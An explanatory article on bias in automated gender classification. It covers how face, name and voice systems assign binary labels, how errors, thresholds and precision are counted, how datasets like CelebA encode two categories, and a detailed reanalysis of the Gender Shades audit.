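# Bias in automated gender classification: audits, critiques and fairness metrics

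## What automated gender classification is and how its errors are counted

Automated gender classification, also called automatic gender recognition (AGR) in the technical literature, is the use of software to assign a gender to a person, usually "male" or "female", from a photograph of the face, a name, a voice recording or other data. Researchers have worked on it since at least the early 1990s, and several large technology companies have sold it as a standard feature of their image-analysis services. Much of the argument about it is based on audits, in which researchers run a system on cases whose labels they already know and compare its error rates between groups. The best-known audit, Gender Shades (2018), found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, as Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) recount in *Fairness Through Feedback*.

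In Amazon's Rekognition service, for example, a customer submits an image and the software returns a record for each face it finds. The sample record on the *detect-faces* reference page from Amazon Web Services (AWS) lists the gender as "Male" with a confidence of 99.57, along with an estimated age of 32 to 48, a beard and no smile. The confidence score applies only to that face, whereas an accuracy rate has to be measured on many faces with known labels. The AWS page *Gender* says the prediction is based on physical appearance in the particular image and warns customers against using it to determine anyone's gender identity. It gives the example of a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings, whom the software might label female.

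Face recognition software determines whose face is in an image by converting each face into a template, a list of numbers, and comparing two templates (National Academies, *Facial Recognition Technology*, 2024). A gender classifier labels a single face without comparing it to another. Both start by finding a face and extracting features from it (the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* lists detection, feature extraction and comparison as the steps of recognition), but the National Academies describe the machinery as "entirely different". An error rate measured on one task therefore can't be used as an estimate for the other. Media coverage generally did not distinguish between the two, according to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests both, and has split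 its programme into one branch for recognition and another for face analysis, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* page.

### From photograph to label

*Vision-based Human Gender Recognition* (Ng, Tay and Goi, 2012) divides a face-based system into four steps, and Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) still use the same division.

The system first has to find the face and crop the image around it, and this step already affects the results. If the detector finds only faces turned roughly straight toward the camera, the later steps process only those faces, and any test that relies on the same detector covers only those faces too.

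The software then normalises the image. It evens out brightness and contrast, aligns the face, shrinks the image and may cut away the hair and neck, to keep incidental differences between photographs from affecting the classification. Ng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a classifier will learn from cues such as brightness and size if it can, which makes its performance look better than it is.

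The third step, feature extraction, reduces the face to a set of numbers that might help to distinguish women from men. Older systems used either geometric or appearance-based methods. Geometric methods measured distances between landmarks. One researcher marked 40 points on each face by hand, calculated 22 distances from them and reduced these to five dimensions. Appearance-based methods used the pixels directly, and one influential system used images of only 21 by 12 pixels. Neural networks now learn useful features from large collections of images, so nobody has to choose them in advance. These features carry a lot of information about gender even when the developers had another purpose. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained simple classifiers on features from general-purpose models and reached about 99.9% accuracy with most of the models on AgeDB,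 a set of face images with gender annotations.

Finally, a classifier uses the features to assign a label. It has learned a boundary between the possible labels, nearly always two, from labelled examples, and it labels each new face according to which side of that boundary the face falls on. Many classifiers also give a score for how far towards "male" or "female" the face falls. *Human Gender Classification* (2015) treats evaluation, which measures performance on a test database, as a further stage.

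Name-based systems look up how often women and men have a given first name and return the more common gender. Voice systems use pitch and a numerical summary of the sound's spectrum. Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham's *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism* lists both voice methods, along with classification from body shape and gait.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, now produce gender labels as a by-product, but whether a model acts as a gender classifier can depend on the question. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four such models on generated pictures of people at work whose faces were missing or hidden. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned a gender. When asked for a one-word guess at the person's gender, all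 four labelled every firefighter male, along with 88% to 97% of the hairdressers, although 92% of American hairdressers are women.

### What people use it for

Advertising is the most familiar use. A screen with a camera estimates a viewer's gender and picks an advertisement to suit, such as wallets for men and handbags for women in Ng and colleagues' example. Passers-by may not know this is happening. Hamidi and colleagues cite news reports of public advertising screens whose use of the technology became known only when one of them malfunctioned. In Japan, vending machines have recommended drinks based on the customer's apparent age and gender, and Ng and colleagues report that sales rose.

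Shops can use the same equipment to count customers by gender. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms* (Ngan and Grother, 2015), a NIST evaluation, describes a store that uses these counts to help decide how to divide its range between women's and men's products. Social research also uses such totals. AWS considers its labels best suited to aggregate statistics that don't require identifying individuals, such as the percentage of women among a social media platform's users. It advises against using them for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services.

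Using gender classification for access control conflicts with that advice. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, told VentureBeat in April 2019 that a housing development about to open in Hong Kong used gender recognition to help check whether someone lived there. Keyes is the only source for this account. In its evaluation, NIST considers a related scenario, a camera at the entrance to a women's locker room that alerts an operator when it detects a man.

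Critics most readily cite a friendlier case. On 18 March 2019, Equal Pay Day in Germany, the Berlin transport company BVG sold a *Frauenticket* (women's ticket) at 21% off, to match the gap between women's and men's average pay. A day ticket cost €5.50 instead of €7, and an annual ticket €601.15 instead of €761, according to The Local. More than 600 ordinary machines sold the ticket. Men could also buy it, but inspectors would treat a man using one as a fare dodger, and Euronews (2019) also reported that men who paid less than the full fare risked a fine.

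Only one ticket machine, in the Alexanderplatz underground station, classified riders. According to the advertising agency's award entry at Love the Work (2019), it used gender recognition to "identify women". A second entry, at Effie (2019), also describes a single additional machine with this function. MediaMonks, a company that worked on the campaign, wrote more cautiously in Ads of the World's *Equal Pay Day FrauenTicket Machine* (2019) that the machine "attempted to assess" whether riders qualified. (VentureBeat wrongly referred to "some ticket machines" and gave the occasion as International Women's Day.) A woman whom the machine took for a man could still buy her ticket at an ordinary machine, so the mistake did her little harm beyond the insult. The agency's list of results includes 1,500 articles and reports and a 3,600% rise in ticket sales, but no count of women whom the machine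 turned away.

### Sex, gender identity and gender expression

Counting a classifier's errors requires first deciding whether its label should describe sex, gender identity or gender expression, which everyday language mixes up. Sex refers to bodily characteristics such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive organs. Officials usually record it at birth as male or female, although intersex people have characteristics that do not fully match either. Gender identity is the gender a person understands themselves to have. Gender expression is how a person presents through hair, clothes, make-up and manner. The three often match, but a man who puts on visible make-up changes his gender expression without changing his sex or gender identity.

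A cisgender person's gender identity matches the sex recorded at birth, and a transgender person's differs from it. Non-binary people have a gender identity that is not simply man or woman. Hamidi and colleagues use "transgender" to include them, as do Quaresmini and Zanotti. A person or a machine misgenders someone by treating or describing them as a gender they are not.

Auditors need a reference label for every case, which is the label they treat as correct. (Technical papers call this the "ground truth".) The label might record sex, gender identity or another person's impression of a photograph, and researchers dispute which of these a system should be judged against. Auditors have to choose one, but they count errors the same way whichever they choose.

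### Counting the errors

Suppose auditors run a system on 100 women and 100 men. The system labels 10 of the women as men and 5 of the men as women.

| | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" | Recall | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 men | 5 | 95 | 95% | 5% |
| Everyone with this label | 95 | 105 | | |
| Precision of the label | 90/95 = 94.7% | 95/105 = 90.5% | | |

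Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of a group's members whom the system labels correctly. For women it is 90 out of 100, and the error rate is the remaining 10%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of people given a group's label who belong to that group. Of the 95 people the system labeled as women, 90 are women, so precision is 94.7%. Recall matters most to a woman who wants the system to classify her correctly, while precision is more useful to a shop manager reading "95 women visited today."

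Precision also changes with the ratio of women to men, even when the error rates, and therefore recall, stay the same. If the same system classifies 100 women and 1,000 men with the same error rates, it will label 90 of the women and 50 of the men as women. Recall for women is still 90%, but the precision of the label "woman" falls to 90 out of 140, or 64.3%. A precision figure from a balanced test set therefore cannot be assumed to hold where the system classifies far more men than women.

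Overall accuracy is the share of all cases labelled correctly. In the table it is 92.5%, which hides the fact that there are twice as many errors for women as for men. Overall accuracy can be much more misleading when a test set contains far more men than women. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public test set that researchers have often used, has 10,256 images of men and 2,977 of women, so software that always answered "male" would score 77.5%.

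Error counts can also leave out images that an algorithm fails to classify. Ngan and Grother tested nine algorithms on 951,766 visa photographs and police mugshots, and calculated accuracy only over the images for which an algorithm gave an answer. They acknowledge that this can make software that often gives no answer look more accurate than it is. One algorithm, from the research organisation MITRE, gave no answer for about 15% of the images and classified 90.8% of the others correctly. If each missing answer counted as an error, its accuracy would be around 77%.

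Then there is the threshold, the score above which a system gives one label and not the other. In the NIST tests a score of 0 meant certainty that the person was male and 1 certainty that the person was female. Wherever the operator sets the threshold *T*, two kinds of error follow:

- false male rate = women with a score below *T* ÷ all women
- false female rate = men with a score of *T* or more ÷ all men

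Raising *T* can only move people from "woman" to "man". This corrects the labels of some men and mislabels some women who had been labelled correctly. In the example above, a higher threshold might cut the number of mislabelled men from 5 to 1 and raise the number of mislabelled women from 10 to 20. Recall would then be 99% for men and 80% for women. Lowering *T* has the opposite effect. An operator can thus reduce one group's errors by increasing the other's, without improving the software, and part of any gap in error rates between women and men may come from the choice of threshold.

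Ngan and Grother measured this trade-off for the locker-room camera. They set the threshold so that only 1% of men would be classified as women. At that threshold, the most accurate algorithm, from the Japanese company NEC, classified 10% of women as men, and the other six algorithms that supplied usable scores misclassified between 13% and 31% of women. At the ordinary setting, on the larger set of images, the NEC algorithm had misclassified 4.4% of women and 2.5% of men.

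The evaluation describes the strict setting as ensuring that 99% of the people entering are women. This percentage is the system's precision, which depends on who arrives as well as on the threshold. About 98.9% of the people the NEC algorithm let pass would be women if equal numbers of women and men arrived, but only 90% would be if ten men arrived for every woman. Presumably few men come to the door of a women's locker room, so the share there would be above 99%. The alerts would be less reliable. If 100 women and 5 men came to the door, the algorithm would raise about 15 alerts, 10 of them for women.

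A single threshold can also produce different error rates within a group. The same NEC algorithm correctly classified 97.3% of women in their twenties but only 84.1% of women aged 71 to 80. For men in the same age bands, the figures were 98.7% and 97.0%. Ngan and Grother suggest pairing the classifier with software that estimates age and lowering the threshold for people who appear older. This would classify more old women correctly but misclassify more old men.

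## How systems come to have only two categories

Researchers and companies decide how many gender categories a system has when they define the task in research papers, label the images or recordings from which the software learns, and design the output that developers buy. These choices tend to reinforce one another. Moving a threshold later affects which of the two labels a person gets, but not the number of labels.

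### Research papers

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined how pattern recognition researchers understand gender by searching the archives of seven highly cited publications in the field. Keyes found 58 papers from 1995 to 2017 that involved classifying faces by gender. Gender classification was the main subject of 28 papers, and the other 30 used it as a test case for a more general method.

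Keyes then checked each paper for three assumptions that sociologists have found in the traditional Western view of gender: that there are only two genders, that a person's gender cannot change, and that physical features determine it.

| Assumption | All 58 papers | 28 papers focused on gender | 30 other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 94.8% | 92.9% | 96.7% |
| Unchangeable | 72.4% | 71.4% | 73.3% |
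| Physiological | 60.3% | 82.1% | 40% |

Keyes counted both stated and implied assumptions. Some researchers wrote that the task was to decide whether a face belonged to a man or a woman, while others just listed their labels as "male/female" without mentioning that anything might be missing. Keyes counted both as binary. For the physiological assumption, Keyes looked for statements that the software relied on features such as the mouth or the area around the eyes, or on differences in shape between male and female faces.

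The assumption that gender cannot change was usually implicit. One research team discussed a photograph tagged as female and wrote that they suspected "it is a man in a wig". Keyes counted this as an example because the team had not considered that the person might be transgender. Another team listed gender with age and race as "biological traits", which Keyes took to mean traits that people cannot alter.

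Keyes counted a paper as binary if it used two labels without comment, but did not count a paper as treating gender as unchangeable if it never raised the possibility of change. The 3 papers not counted as binary and the 16 not counted as treating gender as unchangeable did not make their position clear, so they don't represent a rival view. The physiological figure for the 30 other papers is low for a similar reason, since many of them hardly discussed gender. A few papers relied on grooming and make-up instead of physiology, for example by treating a goatee as a sign of a man and lipstick as a sign of a woman.

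The binary figure is the most reliable of the three, because anyone can check how many labels a paper used. The figure for unchangeability depends more on interpretation. A remark about a wig shows only what one team thought of one photograph, and people's ages do change, though not by choice. Keyes also acknowledges that the search may have missed influential papers in more specialised publications, but thinks they probably wouldn't change the overall result.

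Keyes also read 12 papers in human-computer interaction that used gender classification as a tool. Nearly all studied behaviour on social networks, and most used common commercial software. None of the papers mentioned transgender people, described the software's model of gender or noted any limitation in it.

One of these research teams checked the software's accuracy by searching Twitter profiles for words such as "wife", "mom", "husband" and "dude", and comparing them with the software's labels. The software labelled 82% of 2,433 users with a female term as female, and 86% of 2,033 users with a male term as male. This compared the labels with people's descriptions of themselves, but only for people who had used a word from one of two lists. Another team cited the software's average confidence of about 95% as a sign of reliability. A third justified its choice by citing an earlier study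 that had found the software reliable. In this way, social researchers could adopt a supplier's two categories without having to defend them.

Research on voices shows much the same pattern. In *Beyond the binary*, Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024) reviewed 107 papers on sex or gender published between 2013 and 2023 at Interspeech, a speech research conference. Only 12 were about automated gender classification, so the review covers a much wider range of work than Keyes's. Of all 107 papers, 86% presented gender as binary, 73.8% did not define it, and 80.4% did not distinguish it from sex. Definitions had become somewhat more common by 2023, but most papers still lacked one. Sanchez and colleagues attribute the binary treatment mostly to the available datasets, many of which have only male and female labels.

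### Labelled datasets

A classifier trained on examples labelled "male" or "female" can only assign one of those two labels. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) investigated where such labels come from. They collected 277 papers on facial analysis from 2014 to 2019, listed the 160 databases that these papers mentioned, and read the documentation of 92 image databases.

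Of the 92, 34 had no information about race or gender and 25 gave only overall figures, such as the percentage of women. The other 33 had labels for individual images. All 33 recorded gender, while only 15 recorded race.

Almost all of these databases had two gender categories. The exception was RAF-DB, a collection of faces showing emotions, whose creators listed 5% as "unsure". This label recorded the labellers' doubt rather than another gender. Some databases recorded gender indirectly. FAMILY101 labelled people as sons, daughters, mothers and so on, while PubFig, a set of photographs of public figures, had the labels "male" and "attractive woman" but not "female".

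Database creators wrote at length about lighting, image quality and camera angles, but their documentation rarely explained the gender labels. Scheuerman and colleagues found a description of the labelling process for only 4 of the 33 databases, and only 2 of those 4 cited a source for their gender categories.

One of the two databases with a source was the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, the collection of politicians' photographs used in Gender Shades. Its creators inferred gender from names, titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", and appearance. They used two categories because the systems they were testing did. Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, followed the same practice with 400 photographs they assembled to test two commercial services. A two-label product is hard to score in any other way, but this practice means an audit can reproduce the product's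 categories even when the auditors object to them.

### Who assigns the labels

The people photographed usually have no say in how their gender is labelled. For PubFig, three online workers did each labelling job, and a label was kept only if all three agreed. More recent projects often use a majority vote. For *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a collection of photographs and artworks, at least three people labelled each image, and the majority decided every attribute, including "male" or "female".

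In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) also used the majority vote of three annotators, who could choose only between men and women, to label 1,500 celebrity photographs and 10,000 computer-generated faces. Because a generated face does not belong to a real person with a gender identity, its label can only record the annotators' impression. Lafargue and colleagues call the two categories a limited view of gender and regret the lack of datasets with more categories.

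When three annotators choose between two options, a majority vote always produces a label, and the label doesn't show whether they disagreed. Suppose that a face looks ambiguous, and that each annotator independently has a 60% chance of choosing "woman". All three will agree only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). A majority vote would label the face "woman" about 65% of the time and "man" the rest. PubFig's rule, which requires unanimity, would leave the face without a gender label 72% of the time, and so would remove most ambiguous cases like this one from the data.

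Software now does some of the labelling. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) used FairFace, a model that estimates gender and ethnicity, to label people in two collections of images used to estimate where people are looking. A human annotator then corrected the model's apparent mistakes. An annotator who was not confident about the model's answer could mark a person's ethnicity as "Unsure", but there was no such option alongside the two gender labels.

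*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) automated the process on a far larger scale. LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web, which developers use to train image generators and other models. The researchers had three existing models label a sample of 3 million cropped images of people, chose 100,000 on which the models mostly agreed, and trained a new classifier on 80% of these. The classifier then labelled nearly 200 million crops.

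The classifier had four possible answers: "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". "Mixed" meant that people of different genders appeared in the same crop, and "unclear" meant that no person or no gender cues were visible. Neither describes a third gender, although "unclear" allows the software not to guess. The classifier reached 97.2% accuracy on held-out examples, but these came from the same selection, so they were cases on which other models had already agreed.

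Girrbach and colleagues also compared the classifier's labels with those of two human annotators on 648 images. The classifier never labelled as male anyone the annotators had labelled female, or the reverse. The disagreements arose because it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when the person was mostly hidden and the annotators had chosen "unclear".

A dataset can end up with only two gender categories even when people label themselves. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) audited six speech collections whose speakers had all stated their own gender. Three had only male and female labels. One of these, Meta's Fairspeech, had offered speakers a non-binary option, but its creators left out those who chose it because there were too few of their recordings to produce reliable results. The statistical concern is reasonable, but leaving these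 speakers out means that users of the released data cannot discover they existed.

Mozilla's Common Voice has the opposite problem. Contributors can choose "non-binary" or "transgender", yet Sheppard and colleagues found that none of the 94,911 speakers in the English version they examined had done so. They suggest that openly identifying as queer carries a risk of discrimination and surveillance. The options are also mutually exclusive, so a transgender woman has to choose between "female/feminine" and "transgender". (Sanchez and colleagues had described Common Voice as including a small percentage of transgender, non-binary or intersex speakers, so the count may depend on the version or language.)

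### The "Male" label in CelebA

In CelebA, a widely used collection of 202,599 celebrity images, each image has 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as "Smiling", "Wearing Lipstick" and "Attractive". One of them is "Male", and there is no separate attribute for women. Researchers usually read a "no" as "female", but it records only that the labellers did not consider the person male.

CelebA's creators said only that "a professional labeling company" had assigned the attributes, as Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) point out in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*. Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 of the images to test how consistently people could apply the attributes. They disagreed about "Male" in 23 cases, compared with 377 for "Attractive" and 490 for "Pointy Nose".

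Wu and colleagues then checked the original labels for contradictions. Only 12 of 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces had conflicting values for "Male", the lowest inconsistency of any attribute. They also had two people agree on corrected values for samples of the images. Compared with those values, the original label was wrong for 4.2% of the sampled images marked male and 0.18% of those marked not male.

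This agreement is good evidence that people looking at celebrity photographs usually assign the same one of two labels. It is much weaker evidence that the labels match the celebrities' own gender identities, because every annotator judged from appearance, and a photograph can give most viewers the same wrong impression.

Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, describe the dataset's "Male" attribute as perceived sex, because there is little documentation of who assigned it or how they handled ambiguous faces. The attribute's correlation with "Wearing Lipstick" is −0.79, where −1 would mean that every image had exactly one of the two. A classifier trained on these images can therefore label many of them correctly by detecting lipstick.

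Park and He also grouped the attributes by how they occurred together. One group combined youth, make-up, jewellery and smiling, and another combined "Male" with facial hair, grey hair, neckties and signs of ageing. They then estimated how likely a face in each group was to be labelled "Attractive".

| Group of attributes | Faces labelled female | Faces labelled male |
|---|---|---|
| Youth, make-up, jewellery | 74.7% | 28.4% |
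| Ageing, facial hair, neckties | 5.9% | 9.9% |

Women received the favourable label more often than men overall, but the difference between the two groups was much greater among women. Few images of women fell into the second group, so the estimate for women is imprecise, and faces within each group still varied. Park and He therefore do not claim that the annotators would have judged otherwise identical faces differently. Their results do show that CelebA's labels reflect conventions about how women and men should look, which a model can learn along with the labels.

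### What developers receive

The final step turns the classifier's calculation into an answer that a developer can use. A standard two-category classifier combines the features of a face into a single number, *z*, which is positive if they point towards "female" and negative if they point towards "male". It converts *z* into two scores:

- p(female) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))
- p(male) = 1 − p(female)

The constant *e* is about 2.718. If *z* is 0, both scores are 0.5. If *z* is 2, the score for "female" is about 0.88 and the score for "male" is about 0.12. If *z* is −2, the two scores are reversed.

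The two scores always add up to 1, so if the software picks the label with the higher score, that score will be at least 0.5, whoever or whatever is in the picture. A developer will never see a score of 0.2 for both labels, which might have suggested that neither was suitable.

A high score does not solve this problem, because it only compares the two labels with each other. Dividing p(female) by p(male) gives e^z, so *z* measures how much the features favour one label over the other. Many neural networks first calculate a separate raw score for each label, and *z* is the difference between them. If the raw scores are 6 for "female" and 2 for "male", *z* is 4 and p(female) is about 0.98. Raw scores of −2 and −6 give the same *z* and the same probability, so the formula discards the information that both labels had much weaker support in the second case.

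A system can be confident and wrong even about a person whom one of its two labels fits. In the test by Rondina and colleagues, about 5% of predictions for boys and men with Down syndrome were wrong with a confidence of at least 99%, the level Amazon's guidance recommended for sensitive uses. Better calibration would make confidence scores more trustworthy by adjusting them so that 99% of answers scored at 0.99 are correct. But developers calibrate scores against reference labels, and if those labels have only two values, a well-calibrated system can still give a non-binary person a score of 0.99 for "female".

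In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) looked at how ten commercial services presented their results before testing the accuracy of some of them. They read the documentation and submitted stock images of people, animals, objects and scenery. Eight of the services classified gender, all using exactly two categories. Five of these supplied a score with the label. The other three, Baseapp, Face++ and Microsoft, gave only the label, so their customers could not tell a close decision from a clear one.

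As the formula predicts, no score for the chosen gender was below 0.5. Kairos and Clarifai both returned a score for each label. In one example, Kairos gave 0.99999 for male and 0.00001 for female, which add up to 1. For a picture of a young woman standing next to a statue, Clarifai gave 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. These scores were almost equal, but a program that read only the winning label would have recorded her as female, just as it would with a score of 0.99.

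Unlike the others, Clarifai called its classifier "gender appearance" and its categories "masculine" and "feminine". These terms describe gender expression and don't imply that software can determine someone's sex. But there were still only two categories, and a customer could save "feminine" as "woman" in a database. AWS likewise now tells developers that Rekognition's predictions are "gender binary (male/female)", but the system still has only two categories.

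Most of the services also offered free-form image labelling, which lists whatever the software detects in a picture. Google had no gender classifier, but labels of this kind could still be gendered, such as "woman", "boy" and "aunt". The software scores each label separately, so the scores need not add up to 1. For the picture with the statue, Clarifai returned "boy" at 0.91 and "girl" at 0.904, along with "child" at 0.986 and "adult" at 0.893. The statue may have contributed to this result, but Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker often saw seemingly contradictory labels for one image, such as "boy", "daughter" and "son".

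A company's free-form labels could also differ in confidence from its gender classifier. Amazon's labelling software gave one image the label "female" with a score of 0.612, while its gender classifier gave the same answer with a score of 0.992. This suggests that the company developed the two functions separately.

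## The Gender Shades audit

NIST's 2015 test of gender classifiers was far larger than any before it. All nine algorithms were less accurate for women than for men, by 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points. Ngan and Grother measured accuracy for each gender as recall. They suggested that high error rates for older women might explain part of the gap, but did not investigate causes.

NIST also compared the algorithms' accuracy on visa applicants aged 11 to 40 from 14 places, using nationality as a rough substitute for ethnicity. Most of the algorithms were least accurate for applicants from Taiwan and Japan, and tended to mislabel men from those places as women. None of the 14 places was in Africa or the Caribbean, and NIST did not record anyone's skin type.

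Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran a picture of her own face through several online demonstrations of face analysis software, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project page. Two did not find a face, and two others misgendered her. This led her to ask whether the errors were peculiar to her own features or would also occur with a larger group of people.

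In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial gender classification services and compared their errors for each combination of gender and skin type. They believed this was the first intersectional evaluation of gender classification from faces. One of the three services was Microsoft's, and Gebru worked at Microsoft Research.

### A benchmark of parliamentarians

The auditors first checked whether they could use an existing collection of photographs. They labelled the skin type in one image of each person in two public collections, and found that 79.6% of the people in IJB-A and 86.2% of those in Adience had lighter skin. The US government had released IJB-A as a geographically diverse collection, but only 22 of its 500 people were darker-skinned women, so software could have misclassified all 22 and still been 95.6% accurate.

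Gender Shades introduced its own image collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, made from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had unusually high proportions of women, and most people in the three African countries have much darker skin than most people in the three Nordic ones. Politicians are also public figures whose portraits are freely available on government websites.

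The auditors labeled skin type with the Fitzpatrick scale, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised in 1975 to estimate how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It runs from type I, very pale skin that burns easily and never tans, to type VI, very dark skin that never burns. Three annotators, including both authors, assigned a type to each portrait, and a surgical dermatologist made the final decision. The auditors classed types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

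Buolamwini and Gebru classified faces by skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of appearances. The default settings of many cameras also expose light skin better than dark skin, which gave them a reason to expect errors related to skin tone. But the Fitzpatrick scale they used is coarse. Three of its six types can apply to people perceived as White, which leaves few distinctions for everyone else. The scale also does not record hue.

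A dermatologist normally asks patients how their skin responds to the sun, but the auditors had only photographs. Using two broad groups limits the effect of small labelling mistakes, because only confusing type III with type IV moves a person from one group to the other. In *Gender Shades*, the master's thesis that preceded the paper, Buolamwini (2017) used labels from one research assistant without dermatological training. The assistant placed 163 people in type III and 54 in type IV, and counted 596 people as darker-skinned. After the dermatologist's review, the darker-skinned total was 589, so the division into two groups seems fairly stable.

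The gender labels, inferred from names, titles and appearance, record whether the annotators perceived someone as a man or a woman.

In April and May 2017 the auditors submitted the portraits to Microsoft's Face API, IBM's Watson Visual Recognition and Face++, a service from the Chinese company Megvii. The companies' documentation gave no accuracy figures on existing gender classification benchmarks. The auditors included Face++ partly because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Asian countries tended to do better on Asian faces, and Western systems on Western ones. But the benchmark included no Asian parliament, so they could not properly test whether the same was true of gender classification.

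### Errors in the four groups

All three services made the most errors on darker-skinned women.

| Group | Share of benchmark | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

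The two most quoted error rates come from different companies' classifiers. IBM's misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, and Face++'s misclassified 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* mistakenly attributes both figures to one classifier. The largest gap within a single service was IBM's, at 34.4 percentage points. The MIT Media Lab page also wrongly describes some results as only a little over 30% correct. The lowest accuracy for any of the four groups was 65.3%, which is still poor, since random guessing would score about 50%.

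IBM and Face++ effectively tied for last place. The benchmark included about 271 darker-skinned women, so the 0.2-percentage-point difference between the two amounts to less than one person. With a group this small, IBM's figure has a margin of error of nearly six points either way, which is far too little to explain the gap between darker-skinned women and the other groups.

The results also show why the auditors combined gender and skin type. If being a woman and having darker skin each added a fixed amount to the error rate, Face++ would have misclassified 5.9% of darker-skinned women (0.7% for darker-skinned men + 6.0% for lighter-skinned women − 0.8% for lighter-skinned men). It actually misclassified 34.5%. The same calculation gives 7.7% for Microsoft and 18.8% for IBM, but their actual error rates were 20.8% and 34.7%.

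Face++ is the clearest case, because its error rates for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men were almost identical. Someone who tested it only on men would have concluded that skin type made no difference.

### How overall accuracy hid the gap

Overall accuracy on the benchmark was 93.7% for Microsoft, 90.0% for Face++ and 87.9% for IBM. A customer who saw only these figures might have thought the services suitable for everyone. The overall error rate is an average of the four groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the test set. For Microsoft, this is:

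0.213 × 20.8% + 0.250 × 6.0% + 0.233 × 1.7% + 0.303 × 0.0% = 6.3%

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the benchmark, so their high error rate contributed only 4.4 points to Microsoft's overall error rate. In a test set with fewer of them, it would have contributed less. If each service had the same error rates for the four groups on a collection with IJB-A's mix of people, Microsoft's overall error rate would be about 2.2%, and IBM's would fall from 12.1% to about 5.1%.

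Results divided by gender or skin type alone show only part of the problem. Microsoft's service misclassified 10.7% of women and 2.6% of men, and 12.9% of darker-skinned people and 0.7% of lighter-skinned people. But it misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women. This group accounted for 61.0% to 72.4% of the errors made by each of the three services.

In her thesis, Buolamwini considered adapting the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of a more favoured group's. In her version, a system risks discriminating against a group if its accuracy for that group is less than 80% of the overall accuracy its maker advertises. These companies didn't advertise their overall accuracy, but their overall accuracy on the benchmark can be used instead.

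Face++ passes this test for women, since its 78.7% accuracy on them is 87% of its overall accuracy, and for darker-skinned people, at 93%. It fails for darker-skinned women, at 73%. IBM passes and fails for the same groups. Microsoft passes for all three groups even though it misclassified a fifth of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men, which suggests that the threshold is lenient.

### Recall and precision under each other's names

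*Gender Shades* reports four measures for each group: positive predictive value (PPV), error rate, true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). PPV normally means precision and TPR means recall, as in *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022). A calculation from the percentages in *Gender Shades* shows that the paper swaps the two terms.

Microsoft's service labelled about 61 of the 566 women as men and about 18 of the 704 men as women. These counts are estimates based on the paper's error rates (10.7% for women and 2.6% for men) and the thesis's totals, because the paper does not give the counts themselves.

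| | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 566 women | 505 | 61 | 505/566 = 89.2% |
| 704 men | 18 | 686 | 686/704 = 97.4% |
| Everyone with this label | 523 | 747 | |
| Precision of the label | 505/523 = 96.6% | 686/747 = 91.8% | |

Gender Shades gives Microsoft's positive predictive value (PPV) as 89.3% for women and 97.4% for men, and its true positive rate (TPR) as 96.5% for women and 91.7% for men. Calculating precision and recall shows that, allowing for rounding, the "PPV" figures are recall and the "TPR" figures are precision. The same calculation for Face++ and IBM also matches the paper's figures to within about 0.1 points.

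The thesis supports the same conclusion. It reports that Microsoft's classifier labeled 89.46% of women as female and 10.54% as male. These percentages add up to 100% of the women, so the first is recall. The mix-up may have arisen when Buolamwini and Gebru adopted NIST's method. They say they followed NIST in measuring accuracy by PPV, but NIST's formula calculates recall.

The headline error rates are still correct. "Gender Shades" calculates the error rate as one minus "PPV", but the column with that label contains recall, so the result is the share of each group that a service misclassified. As most readers assume, the 34.7% figure means that IBM's service labelled about a third of the darker-skinned women as men.

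The FPR column is more likely to mislead. "Gender Shades" gives Microsoft's false positive rate for women as 8.3%. Under the standard definition, this would mean that the service labelled 8.3% of men as women, but it actually did so for 2.6% of men. The 8.3% is the share of the service's "man" labels that went to women, about 61 out of 747.

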